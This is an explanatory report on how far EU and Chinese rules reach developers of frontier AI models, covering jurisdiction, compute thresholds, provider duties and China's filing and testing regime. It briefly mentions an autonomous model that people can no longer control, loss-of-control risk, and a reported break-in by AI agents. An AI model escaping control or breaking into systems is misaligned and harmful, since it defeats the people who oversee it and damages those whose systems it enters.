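# Whether national AI rules can reach the most capable general-purpose models

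## What it means for a national rule to reach an AI model

National AI rules are laws that a state, or the European Union (EU) on behalf of its 27 members, imposes on companies that build or offer artificial intelligence. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models and sell access to them across much of the world. No international body has authority over those companies. Whether a country's rules reach a particular model therefore depends on where the company, its computers and its customers are, and on what power the country's officials have over each.

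A company with its head office in California may train a model in a data centre in Texas, run it on servers in Ireland and sell access to a bank in Brazil. Brazil's inspectors and courts can act in Brazil, but the training is over and happened in Texas, and the records of it are in California. If the model harms the bank's customers, Brazil has strong reason to regulate, but little besides the bank is within its reach.

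Regulators mostly didn't face this difficulty with older, narrower kinds of AI. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a system that does one task is typically made to order, on the developer's own data and with infrastructure inside a single jurisdiction. For general-purpose models, the same paper gives the example of a developer who trained a model on the personal data of EU residents. The training probably broke EU data-protection law, but it is much less clear how an EU regulator should treat someone who later adapts that model for a local purpose.

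### The models and the companies that build them

The EU's AI Act uses the term *general-purpose AI model* for a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The Act's definition, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces from the consolidated text of July 2026, requires "significant generality" and competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. It covers the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but not a model that only reads chest X-rays.

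*Frontier model* is a looser term for one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and different laws define it differently. Several define it by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The EU, for instance, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (ten trillion trillion operations) belongs in its strictest class. Compute is a crude measure of capability, but developers can estimate it before they have a finished model to test.

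The *provider* is the company that develops a model or service and offers it under its own name. Many providers keep the model on servers they control, where they can alter it or switch it off, and customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Other providers release *open-weight models*, publishing the trained parameters (the weights) so that anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, used an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.AI to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents in July 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model only inside the company that built it, either before release or instead of it. A regulator abroad then has no sale or customer to point to, and may not know that the model exists.

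The developers of the most capable models are based in a few countries. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are American; DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI are Chinese; and Mistral is French. The EU's rules for frontier models therefore apply mostly to foreign companies. *EU's AI Act has a global reach, but leaves European innovation behind*, an August 2026 opinion piece in The Business Times, calls the EU a laggard in AI and a global force in regulating it. That description is fair, except that it undervalues Mistral.

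Those companies release models faster than any legislature can pass laws. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) counts eight models released by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba in ten days of that month, none of them open-weight. One of the eight, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards than the related Claude Fable 5.2, and Anthropic restricts access to it, mainly to organisations that pass its verification programmes. So far, the company largely decides who may use such a model.

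Which model is the most capable depends on the test. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second on its Intelligence Index after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads the index at its maximum setting, and that the leaders tie at 62 points at a lower setting. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which uses their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

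Open-weight models trail closed ones, but a country that lost access to the closed models could still download a fairly capable open-weight model. In September, on an earlier version of its index, Artificial Analysis gave 53 points to the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI and 42 to GLM-5.3 Flash, which was only the third strongest open-weight model.

### Legal scope and enforceability

A state ordinarily regulates a product made abroad by controlling its entry and use at home. For example, a Japanese manufacturer that wants to sell cars in Germany must build them to European standards for brakes and lights. Germany has no authority over the factory in Japan, but its officials can refuse to register a car that fails the standards, customs officers can stop the shipment, and authorities can find the importer at its warehouse.

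The EU wrote its AI Act in this language of product law, with importers, distributors and the CE marking used on toys and kettles. But a model that runs on a foreign server does not go through customs, and the definitions of importer and distributor in Eduverse's copy of the Act cover only AI systems, meaning finished applications, not the general-purpose models underneath. A foreign provider of such a model must instead appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm inside the EU who deals with the authorities on its behalf. This gives the EU somebody within its jurisdiction to hold accountable, but only if the provider obeys the duty to appoint one. A provider that ignores the rest of the Act will presumably ignore this duty too, so a law-firm guide on Mondaq is probably wrong to conclude that there is always somebody to hold accountable.

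Arguments about whether a national rule can "reach" an AI model often confuse the rule's legal scope with its enforceability. The *legal scope* is the set of companies, models and activities that the law covers. *Enforceability* is whether a regulator can in practice obtain information, payment or a change of conduct from those companies. A parliament can widen the scope by adding a sentence to the law, but enforceability depends on things outside the text, such as whether the companies have offices, money or customers in the country.

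International law has long distinguished between applying a law to acts abroad and enforcing it there. In 1926 a French steamer, the *Lotus*, collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people on the Turkish ship. Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch when his ship put in at Constantinople, and France objected. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, held in *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another state" unless a special rule permits it. The court added that this does not by itself prevent a state from applying its law at home to acts that people committed abroad. Turkey had jurisdiction because the harm occurred on a Turkish ship, and it was able to detain the officer because he had come ashore.

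Lawyers usually distinguish a state's power to make rules from its power to judge breaches and its power to impose consequences by force. Each power requires a different degree of contact between the state and its target (Oxman, 2007, *Jurisdiction of States*). A state may not send its agents to perform an official act in another country without that country's consent, so an AI regulator may not inspect a developer's offices abroad without such consent, however broad its statute at home. Passing a broad law can itself draw protests from other governments, Oxman observes, because the law carries an implied threat of enforcement.

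### The grounds on which states claim authority

A state can apply its law to a foreign company only if it can show a sufficient link between itself and what it wants to regulate. The same principles apply to the EU, although it is not a state. States once regulated mainly people, property and acts within their own territory. They now regulate beyond it much more often, partly because there are more multinational corporations, as the International Law Commission's *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) explains.

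Territory remains the basic ground for a state's authority, which covers the people, property and activities within its borders. For AI, that means data centres, offices, staff and users. How far this authority extends to a foreign parent company is disputed. Oxman records a controversy over how far a state may regulate a foreign company on matters unrelated to its business there, or hold it responsible for what a separate affiliate does there. That controversy directly affects a developer whose only local presence is a sales subsidiary.

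Nationality gives a state authority over its own people and companies wherever they act. A company generally has the nationality of the state in which it is incorporated or has its seat. The United States can therefore regulate what OpenAI does in any country, and China can do the same with Alibaba. Only these two states have this authority over most developers of the most capable models.

A state can also set conditions on sales in its market, whoever the seller is. Strictly, this is a form of territorial authority, since the sale takes place within the state, but it works differently in practice because the company can decline to sell. The rules on foreign cars rest on this authority, as does most regulation of frontier AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on how governments could regulate models in use, describes national regimes as binding on foreign providers only when they sell into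 the territory or operate within it.

The widest and most contested ground for jurisdiction is effects, where a state claims authority over conduct abroad because it does harm at home. The EU's highest court accepted a version of this in 2017, in a competition case against the American chipmaker Intel. Intel had granted rebates to Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, on processors manufactured and sold outside Europe for computers built in China. Intel argued that the EU had no jurisdiction over these rebates. The court confirmed the European Commission's jurisdiction and endorsed a test that requires only that an "immediate and substantial effect" in the EU was foreseeable, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech (2017) reported.

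The effects ground has no obvious limit online. In 2000 a French court ordered Yahoo, an American company, to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise through its auction site, although the servers were in the United States and the site was aimed mainly at users there. Oxman objects that content on a global medium potentially affects every state, so every state could claim to regulate it. American courts generally look for activity aimed at the place where the case is being heard. The problem is more acute for AI models. A developer might refuse all European customers, yet a fraudster elsewhere could still use its model to write emails that trick a pensioner in Lyon out of their savings. The AI Act does not claim authority over the model on that basis alone. It covers foreign AI *systems* whose output people use in the EU, but its rules for general-purpose *models* apply to providers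 that place them on the EU market.

Several of these grounds can apply at once, so two states may regulate the same conduct, and one may forbid what the other permits or even requires. Some governments have responded to foreign laws with *blocking statutes*, which prohibit their own nationals from cooperating in the enforcement of those laws. European states used to complain about such conflicts with American antitrust law, before the EU extended its own competition law to foreign companies. Now the United States also objects to the reach of EU law. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* mentions a dispute between the two over whether the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, should apply to American providers of language models.

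### Two sets of rules and five questions

The EU AI Act of 2024, as amended in July 2026 by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, sets duties for every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and further duties for the most capable models. Because the Act is an EU regulation, it binds private companies directly and needs no national law to implement it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) contrasts the Act in this respect with other instruments of international law.

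China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023, govern services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023, unofficial translation). Providers whose services could sway public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities (Library of Congress, 2023). The internet regulator can have "technical measures" taken against services from abroad that break the rules.

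Five questions apply to either set of rules, or to any other. Three concern scope and two concern enforceability. Strength on one question does not make up for failure on another, so heavy fines, for example, have no effect on a model that the rule does not cover.

1. Does the rule cover the company? The answer turns on the grounds above, and for a foreign developer usually on whether it sells in the country.

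2. Does it cover the model? Legislators have to draw a line somewhere, by compute, by capability or by the kind of content a model produces. Developers know where the line is.

3. Does it cover the activity? Training a model, using it in-house, selling access to it and publishing its weights are separate acts, and a law may attach to one and ignore the rest. The EU Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Chinese Measures exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering a service to the mainland public.

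4. Can the regulator find out what is happening? The training records and test results are in the company's hands, often abroad. *Beyond Training* rates national regulators as strong on enforcement and gives verification only a supporting role in what they do, while it sees verification as the strength of bodies that coordinate between states. These are the paper's own ratings and not measurements, but they fit the legal position: officials who may not inspect a foreign site without consent depend heavily on what the company tells them.

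5. Can the regulator compel a change? A fine works if there is money within reach, and an order to withdraw a service works if the company wants to keep its other business in the country. Even then the change may be a small one. A company can switch off a feature for users in one country and leave the model exactly as it was for everybody else.

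## How the EU's rules for general-purpose models cover developers abroad

The AI Act covers an American or Chinese developer once it places a general-purpose model on the EU market. This condition, set out in Article 2(1)(a), is easier to meet than the phrase "placing on the market" suggests. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the article with the amendments of July 2026.

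A developer *places a model on the market* when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the Act, mention programming interfaces, software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways to do this. A company in Hangzhou that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, as part of its business, has therefore probably placed the model on the EU market even if it has no European customers. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025, adds that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers only that product in the EU.

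Before placing a general-purpose model on the EU market, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there under Article 54. The representative can file the developer's documents with the *AI Office*, the European Commission department that supervises providers of general-purpose models. Only the Commission, not national regulators, enforces the rules on these models. Article 54 exempts open-source models unless they fall into the Act's strictest class. The AI Office may therefore have no contact in Europe for a smaller open-weight model from abroad, though it can still write to the developer's head office. In late August 2026, the Commission sent questions about safety and security to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

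### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model without giving a number or test that a developer could use to check how "general" its model is. The European Commission therefore added an indicative criterion in its Guidelines. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

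The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final versions. It raised the figure to 10^23 because its examples of models below that level came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it did not consider typical of what the Act should cover.

Compute alone does not determine whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and generates text, but it does not qualify because it does one narrow job. An unusually versatile model can qualify with less compute than the threshold. These borderline cases are unlikely to matter to developers of frontier models, which will be far above the threshold on any reading. The Guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced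 that it will base its enforcement on the Guidelines.

### The threshold for systemic risk

The Act imposes heavier duties on providers of *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gives the examples of a model that makes it easier to develop chemical or biological weapons and an autonomous model that people can no longer control.

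Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model meets the first condition if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. In early 2025 the Commission, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

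The threshold in Article 51 was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, and it appears not to have changed by early December. The Commission could change the figure without a new law, by *delegated act*. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months, or within six if either extends the period.

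A developer can estimate its training compute in advance from two quantities. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training text. For every token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how the parameter should change. Hence the usual approximation:

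training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a company in California plans to train a model with 50 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens of text. The estimated training compute is 6 × (5×10^10) × (3×10^13) = 9×10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. Training a model of the same size on 40 trillion tokens raises the estimate to 1.2×10^25 FLOP, so the presumption applies.

Stopping at 30 trillion tokens may not keep the company below the threshold for long. The threshold applies to cumulative compute, and the European Commission treats any further development after the first large training run as work on the same model. If the company later spends another 2×10^24 FLOP on improving the model's programming, the total reaches 1.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Guidelines therefore tell providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute for as long as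 the model is in use.

Many recent models, including several Chinese ones, use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models the formula should use the number of active parameters, because the Act counts the computation used in training and inactive parameters add none. This choice can decide whether the presumption applies. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 had 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion were active for any one token, and that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3×10^24 FLOP with the active parameters, a third of the threshold, but would give about 6×10^25 with all of them, six times the threshold.

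### What training compute measures badly

The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but chose it partly because one figure covers both model size and the amount of training data.

Efficient models are the main difficulty. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade-press article, objects that an efficient model below the compute threshold may acquire more dangerous capabilities than a wasteful one just above it. The article cites the Austrian regulator RTR's estimate that Meta trained its open-weight Llama 3 405B with about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took less than a tenth of that, and it beat Meta's model on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Yet the Act presumes systemic risk for Meta's model and not for DeepSeek's.

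Training compute also does not reflect what makes a model more capable or more widely used after training. Software around a model, which developers call *scaffolding*, can give it tools and let it work through a task in many steps. A model may also gain so many users that a modest flaw does widespread damage. The European Commission acknowledges that models below the threshold can pose systemic risks for such reasons.

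The fixed threshold of 10^25 also captures old models that are no longer among the most advanced. The capability needed to count among "the most advanced models" rises every year, and the Commission does not read the phrase as a fixed level. Llama 3 405B dates from 2024 and is well behind the frontier of late 2026, but it will stay above the threshold unless the Commission raises the figure.

Missing a capable model is probably worse than catching an outdated one. An outdated model's provider has an incentive to ask for release from the obligations, but the Commission has to find efficient models below the threshold on its own because their providers have no reason to come forward.

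### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, the developer classifies its model first. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity long before a large training run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run begins. The company in California, with its 40 trillion tokens, would therefore have to notify the Commission about a model it had not yet trained, even though the Act generally excludes research and development before release. Its notification would give the estimate to two significant figures (1.2×10^25 FLOP) and explain how the company made it.

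The company may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception and does not belong in the class, but it bears the burden of proof. It should supply benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished, and the Commission strongly advises it to add details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. The argument is more likely to succeed for a model barely over the threshold than for one far above it, because the Commission takes the margin into account.

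Good safeguards do not help with this argument, because in the Commission's view a model with strong protections still poses the risk, and the protections are part of what the provider must do about it. Making the argument does not delay the duties, which apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end when it informs the company, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

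The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts. The criteria include the model's tested capabilities, its number of users and its access to tools. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

The Act addresses efficient models like DeepSeek-V3 through designation. This should work better for open-weight models than for closed ones, since officials can download and test an open-weight model themselves. They can test the version of a closed model that the company sells, but they need the company's help to learn much about how it was made. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify it as required, and the duties then apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

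### What every provider must do

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose models, including models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. Providers must keep technical documentation on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also give information about the model to companies that build it into their own products, subject to the protection of trade secrets. This may be the most useful part of the Act for a European software firm that relies on an American model, because the firm has its own duties that it cannot meet without knowing what the model can and cannot do.

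Providers must also publish a summary of the content they used for training, using a template from the AI Office. For a new model, the summary is due as soon as the provider places it on the market, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General-Purpose AI Obligations*. Outsiders can check whether a company has published its summary, but they cannot check documentation that only officials and customers receive.

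Finally, providers need a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets authors and publishers opt out of having their works automatically copied for data analysis. Under Eduverse's text of Article 53, providers must use state-of-the-art technology to identify and respect those opt-outs.

The copyright duty has the most contentious effect abroad. Copyright law is normally territorial, so American law governs copying that a company does in a Texas data centre. But Recital 106, a paragraph in the Act's explanatory preamble, says that anyone who places a model on the EU market should comply with the duty wherever the training took place. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article, but it cannot create a duty by itself. A developer that did all its copying in the United States could reasonably argue that the duty does not apply to it, and the Court of Justice would have to decide.

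### Additional duties for the most capable models

Providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties under Article 55:

- They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do something dangerous.
- They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", whether these come from the model's development, its release or its use.
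- They must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures.
- They must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

The last of these covers buildings that EU inspectors may not enter without another state's consent. If the company in California keeps its weights in Texas, the EU rules require it to secure them adequately there. Protecting only the servers used for European customers would make little sense if another copy of the same weights were left exposed, so a company that takes the duty seriously will have to secure every copy.

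Because of the words "at Union level", a provider has to assess only the risks its model poses to the EU. If a model were likely to cause harm only in Brazil, Article 55 would not clearly oblige the provider to prevent it. The limit matters little for the gravest risks, because a model that helps someone make a biological weapon endangers people everywhere.

These duties apply throughout a model's life, which the European Commission counts from the start of the large training run. The Commission expects providers to assess risks continuously, with more thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions, so a single round of tests shortly before release would not be enough.

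### What the Code of Practice adds

The articles are brief. Article 55, for example, requires "adequate" cybersecurity without specifying what the AI Office will accept. The *Code of Practice*, which the EU published in July 2025, supplies much of the missing detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with about a thousand participants, and signing it is voluntary for providers. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and its chapter on safety and security, which concerns only models with systemic risk, corresponds to Article 55.

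The safety chapter requires two documents that the Act does not mention by name. The *Safety and Security Framework* describes how the company will identify and test for systemic risks in general, and what level of risk it will accept. The *Model Report* applies the framework to a particular model and explains why the company considers that model safe enough to release. Signatories file both with the AI Office through a secure platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

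The chapter also requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The Code gives signatories between two and fifteen days to make a first report of a serious incident, depending on its severity, whereas the Act requires only that they report it "without undue delay".

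Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* notes that guidance on systemic risk suggests reducing it through staged release and vetted users, and that Anthropic, which signed the Code, limited Claude Mythos to selected partners. The article presents this as the Code's approach in practice. But Anthropic said it restricted access because criminals could misuse the model and defenders needed time to prepare, so it might well have done the same without the Code.

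Signing the Code has a modest legal benefit. A provider can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code does not give it a *presumption of conformity*, which would require the authorities to assume that it complies unless they could show otherwise. Only a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can give a provider that presumption. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

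A company that does not sign the code of practice has the same duties under the Act as one that does. It must show by other adequate means that it meets them, and the AI Office expects it to report how it plans to do so. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

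### Open-source and modified models

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare the documentation that Article 53 requires for authorities and other companies. To qualify for this exemption, they must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary.

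Many models that people call open source would fail this test. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* explains that a licence limited to research or non-commercial use does not qualify. The model must also be strictly free, and even charging for technical support, training or maintenance can count as monetisation.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so Llama 3 405B could not qualify under any licence. The European Commission notes that many protective measures become harder to apply once the weights are public, and that a provider may therefore have to assess and reduce the risks before release. A Chinese developer whose efficient open-weight model fell below the threshold and had a suitable licence would need a copyright policy and a training summary, but no technical documentation, EU representative or safety testing,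 unless the Commission designated the model.

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot know or estimate its training compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10^25 floating-point operations.

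For the hypothetical model trained with 1.2×10^25 FLOP, the threshold for a modifier to become a provider would be 4×10^24 FLOP. A firm in Berlin that adapts the model to German tax law will use far less, so the company in California remains the only provider. This spares thousands of small European firms from duties they could not meet. But compute is a poor test of risk, because removing the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little of it and may make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could instead ask whether the systemic risk has changed significantly, but a modifier who relied on the compute figure would have a fair complaint.

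### Older models and the amendments of 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models that providers place on the market from that date. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026.

The grace period covers few of the models that matter most, because developers replace them so quickly. But when the European Commission adds up compute, it holds that later training by the same developer does not create a new model. A developer could use that reasoning to argue that an updated version of a model first sold in early 2025 is still an old model and gets the extra time.

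In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a law that mainly simplifies and postpones rules for AI systems. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55. The 10^25 threshold, the Commission's power to change it, providers' duties, the open-source exemption and the grace period for older models did not change.

The Omnibus did change the legal position of the Code of Practice. It removed the Commission's power to approve a code by *implementing act*, a binding measure that would have given the code general validity throughout the EU. The legislators reasoned that codes have limited legal effect and do not need such approval. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result; it had already found the 2025 Code adequate. Under Article 56, the Commission can still lay down common rules itself if the AI Office finds a code inadequate,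 and those rules would bind even companies that had not signed a code.

Most of the other changes concern AI systems, but they affect the same developers, who usually sell their own products as well as access to their models. The AI Office already supervised models with systemic risk. It now also has exclusive authority over most systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. OpenAI therefore generally answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT as well as for the underlying model. National authorities remain responsible for systems in certain fields, such as critical infrastructure, and they generally supervise products that unrelated companies build on OpenAI's model.

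The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Once they apply, a developer that supplies a model for such a system will have to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical access to give. New bans on systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. A foreign developer whose chatbot can produce such images must build reasonable and adequate safeguards into it before offering it in the EU, however little compute went into the model.

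## How China's generative-AI rules work and whom they cover

China's Interim Measures apply to services, whereas the EU's rules apply to models. A company in Hangzhou can train a model of any size and has no obligations under the Measures until it uses that model to offer a service to the public in mainland China. The Measures then cover the service, however capable the model is.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the *Interim Measures for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service Management* in 2023 with six other government bodies, including the ministries responsible for industry and public security. Article 2 exempts organisations that do not serve the domestic public, including companies as well as universities and research institutes. The draft of April 2023 had a wider scope. Under Article 22, a company can be a provider even if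 it has no chatbot of its own and only supplies a service through a programming interface.

The domestic public means people in mainland China. Chinese regulations usually treat Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan as outside the border, so a chatbot run from Hong Kong counts as a service from abroad.

### What the Measures require of providers

Most of the duties concern the content a service produces. Under Article 4, content must uphold "core socialist values". It must not damage the national image, incite separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, promote terrorism or obscenity, or spread false and harmful information. Providers must also take steps against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

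Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, which leaves a company little room to argue that the model, not the company, wrote an illegal sentence. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report to the authorities. The provider must also restrict or cut off users who break the law with its service, keep records of what they did, and report them.

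Some duties apply to how models are trained. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information. Under Article 19, officials can require a provider to explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works.

Article 17 requires the security assessment and the algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The filing follows earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The Measures do not define the quoted phrase, but it presumably covers a chatbot that discusses the news with anyone and probably excludes a tool that removes backgrounds from product photographs.

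The article does not expressly require providers to wait for the result before launching, but companies behave as if it did. Reuters reported in The Standard that Chinese developers held back chatbots for months in 2023 while the CAC finished the Measures, and released several major products once the rules took effect. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal output.

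### How a company files a service

A company that wants to launch a chatbot in China must follow one of two procedures. A chatbot built on the company's own model needs a national filing. If the chatbot only calls a model that another company has already filed, the company can register it with the local cyberspace office instead. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of the regulator's regular notices on filing, describes both routes.

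For a national filing, the start-up then has to test the chatbot and gather evidence about it. Under a national standard, assessors check records of where the training data came from, the instructions to the workers who labelled it, a library of forbidden keywords, several banks of test questions, the user agreement and the complaints procedure. They may also interview staff, for example to see whether the person in charge of intellectual property understands the job.

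The start-up applies through its local cyberspace office. The CAC works with other departments to complete the filing at the national level and publishes the result. The start-up must then display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that one-to-one guidance had cut the city's average filing time to two months (*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026). These officials run the process, so the figure is not independent, and companies in provinces with less experience may well wait longer. Even two months is long given how often developers release new models.

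The start-up still has obligations after filing. The standard calls for a new in-house assessment after every important update to the model, and the Measures require the provider to file changes.

By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that rely on a filed model. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Providers therefore completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. About a quarter of all filed services are in Beijing, which has 325, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

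ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) points out that these figures count services, not models or companies, since one company can file several. The CAC's notice does not give the number of failed or abandoned applications, so the figures do not show how hard it is to pass. They do show that filing is a routine procedure that hundreds of providers complete every year.

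### The tests in the national standard

The current standard is *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654-2025), issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China and in effect since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 safety risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as leaking trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights. The last two are inaccurate and unreliable answers, which matter mainly for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

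| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Training data free of illegal or "unhealthy" content | None | 4,000 items by hand and 10% of all data by software | 96% by hand, 98% by software |

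A model can thus give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. It may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should answer, so it cannot pass by refusing everything controversial. Those questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender and health.

A sample of 1,000 answers is large enough to catch most models that fall clearly short. A model whose true rate of clean answers was 88 per cent would reach the 90 per cent mark only about three times in a hundred. The test is weaker in its choice of questions, because a company that assesses its own service also compiles its own bank of 2,000 questions and could choose ones that are unlikely to draw bad answers. The standard limits this somewhat by requiring at least 50 questions on each risk in the first two groups and 20 on each of the others, with monthly updates.

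The 90 per cent mark applies to the model's own output, before other software processes it. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to pass by adding a keyword filter to a model that falls short. It has to change the model or train it differently from the start. The standard also directs providers to reject any training data source with more than 5 per cent illegal or unhealthy content, and to treat safety as one of the main measures of quality during training.

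None of the 31 risks concerns what a skilled attacker could do with a model, or whether people could lose control of it. A request for bomb-making instructions would presumably count under terrorism or content that other laws forbid, but the assessors look for forbidden content in single answers. They do not give the model tools and several hours to see whether it can break into a network. Such a test would be closer to what the EU's Code of Practice expects for the most capable models.

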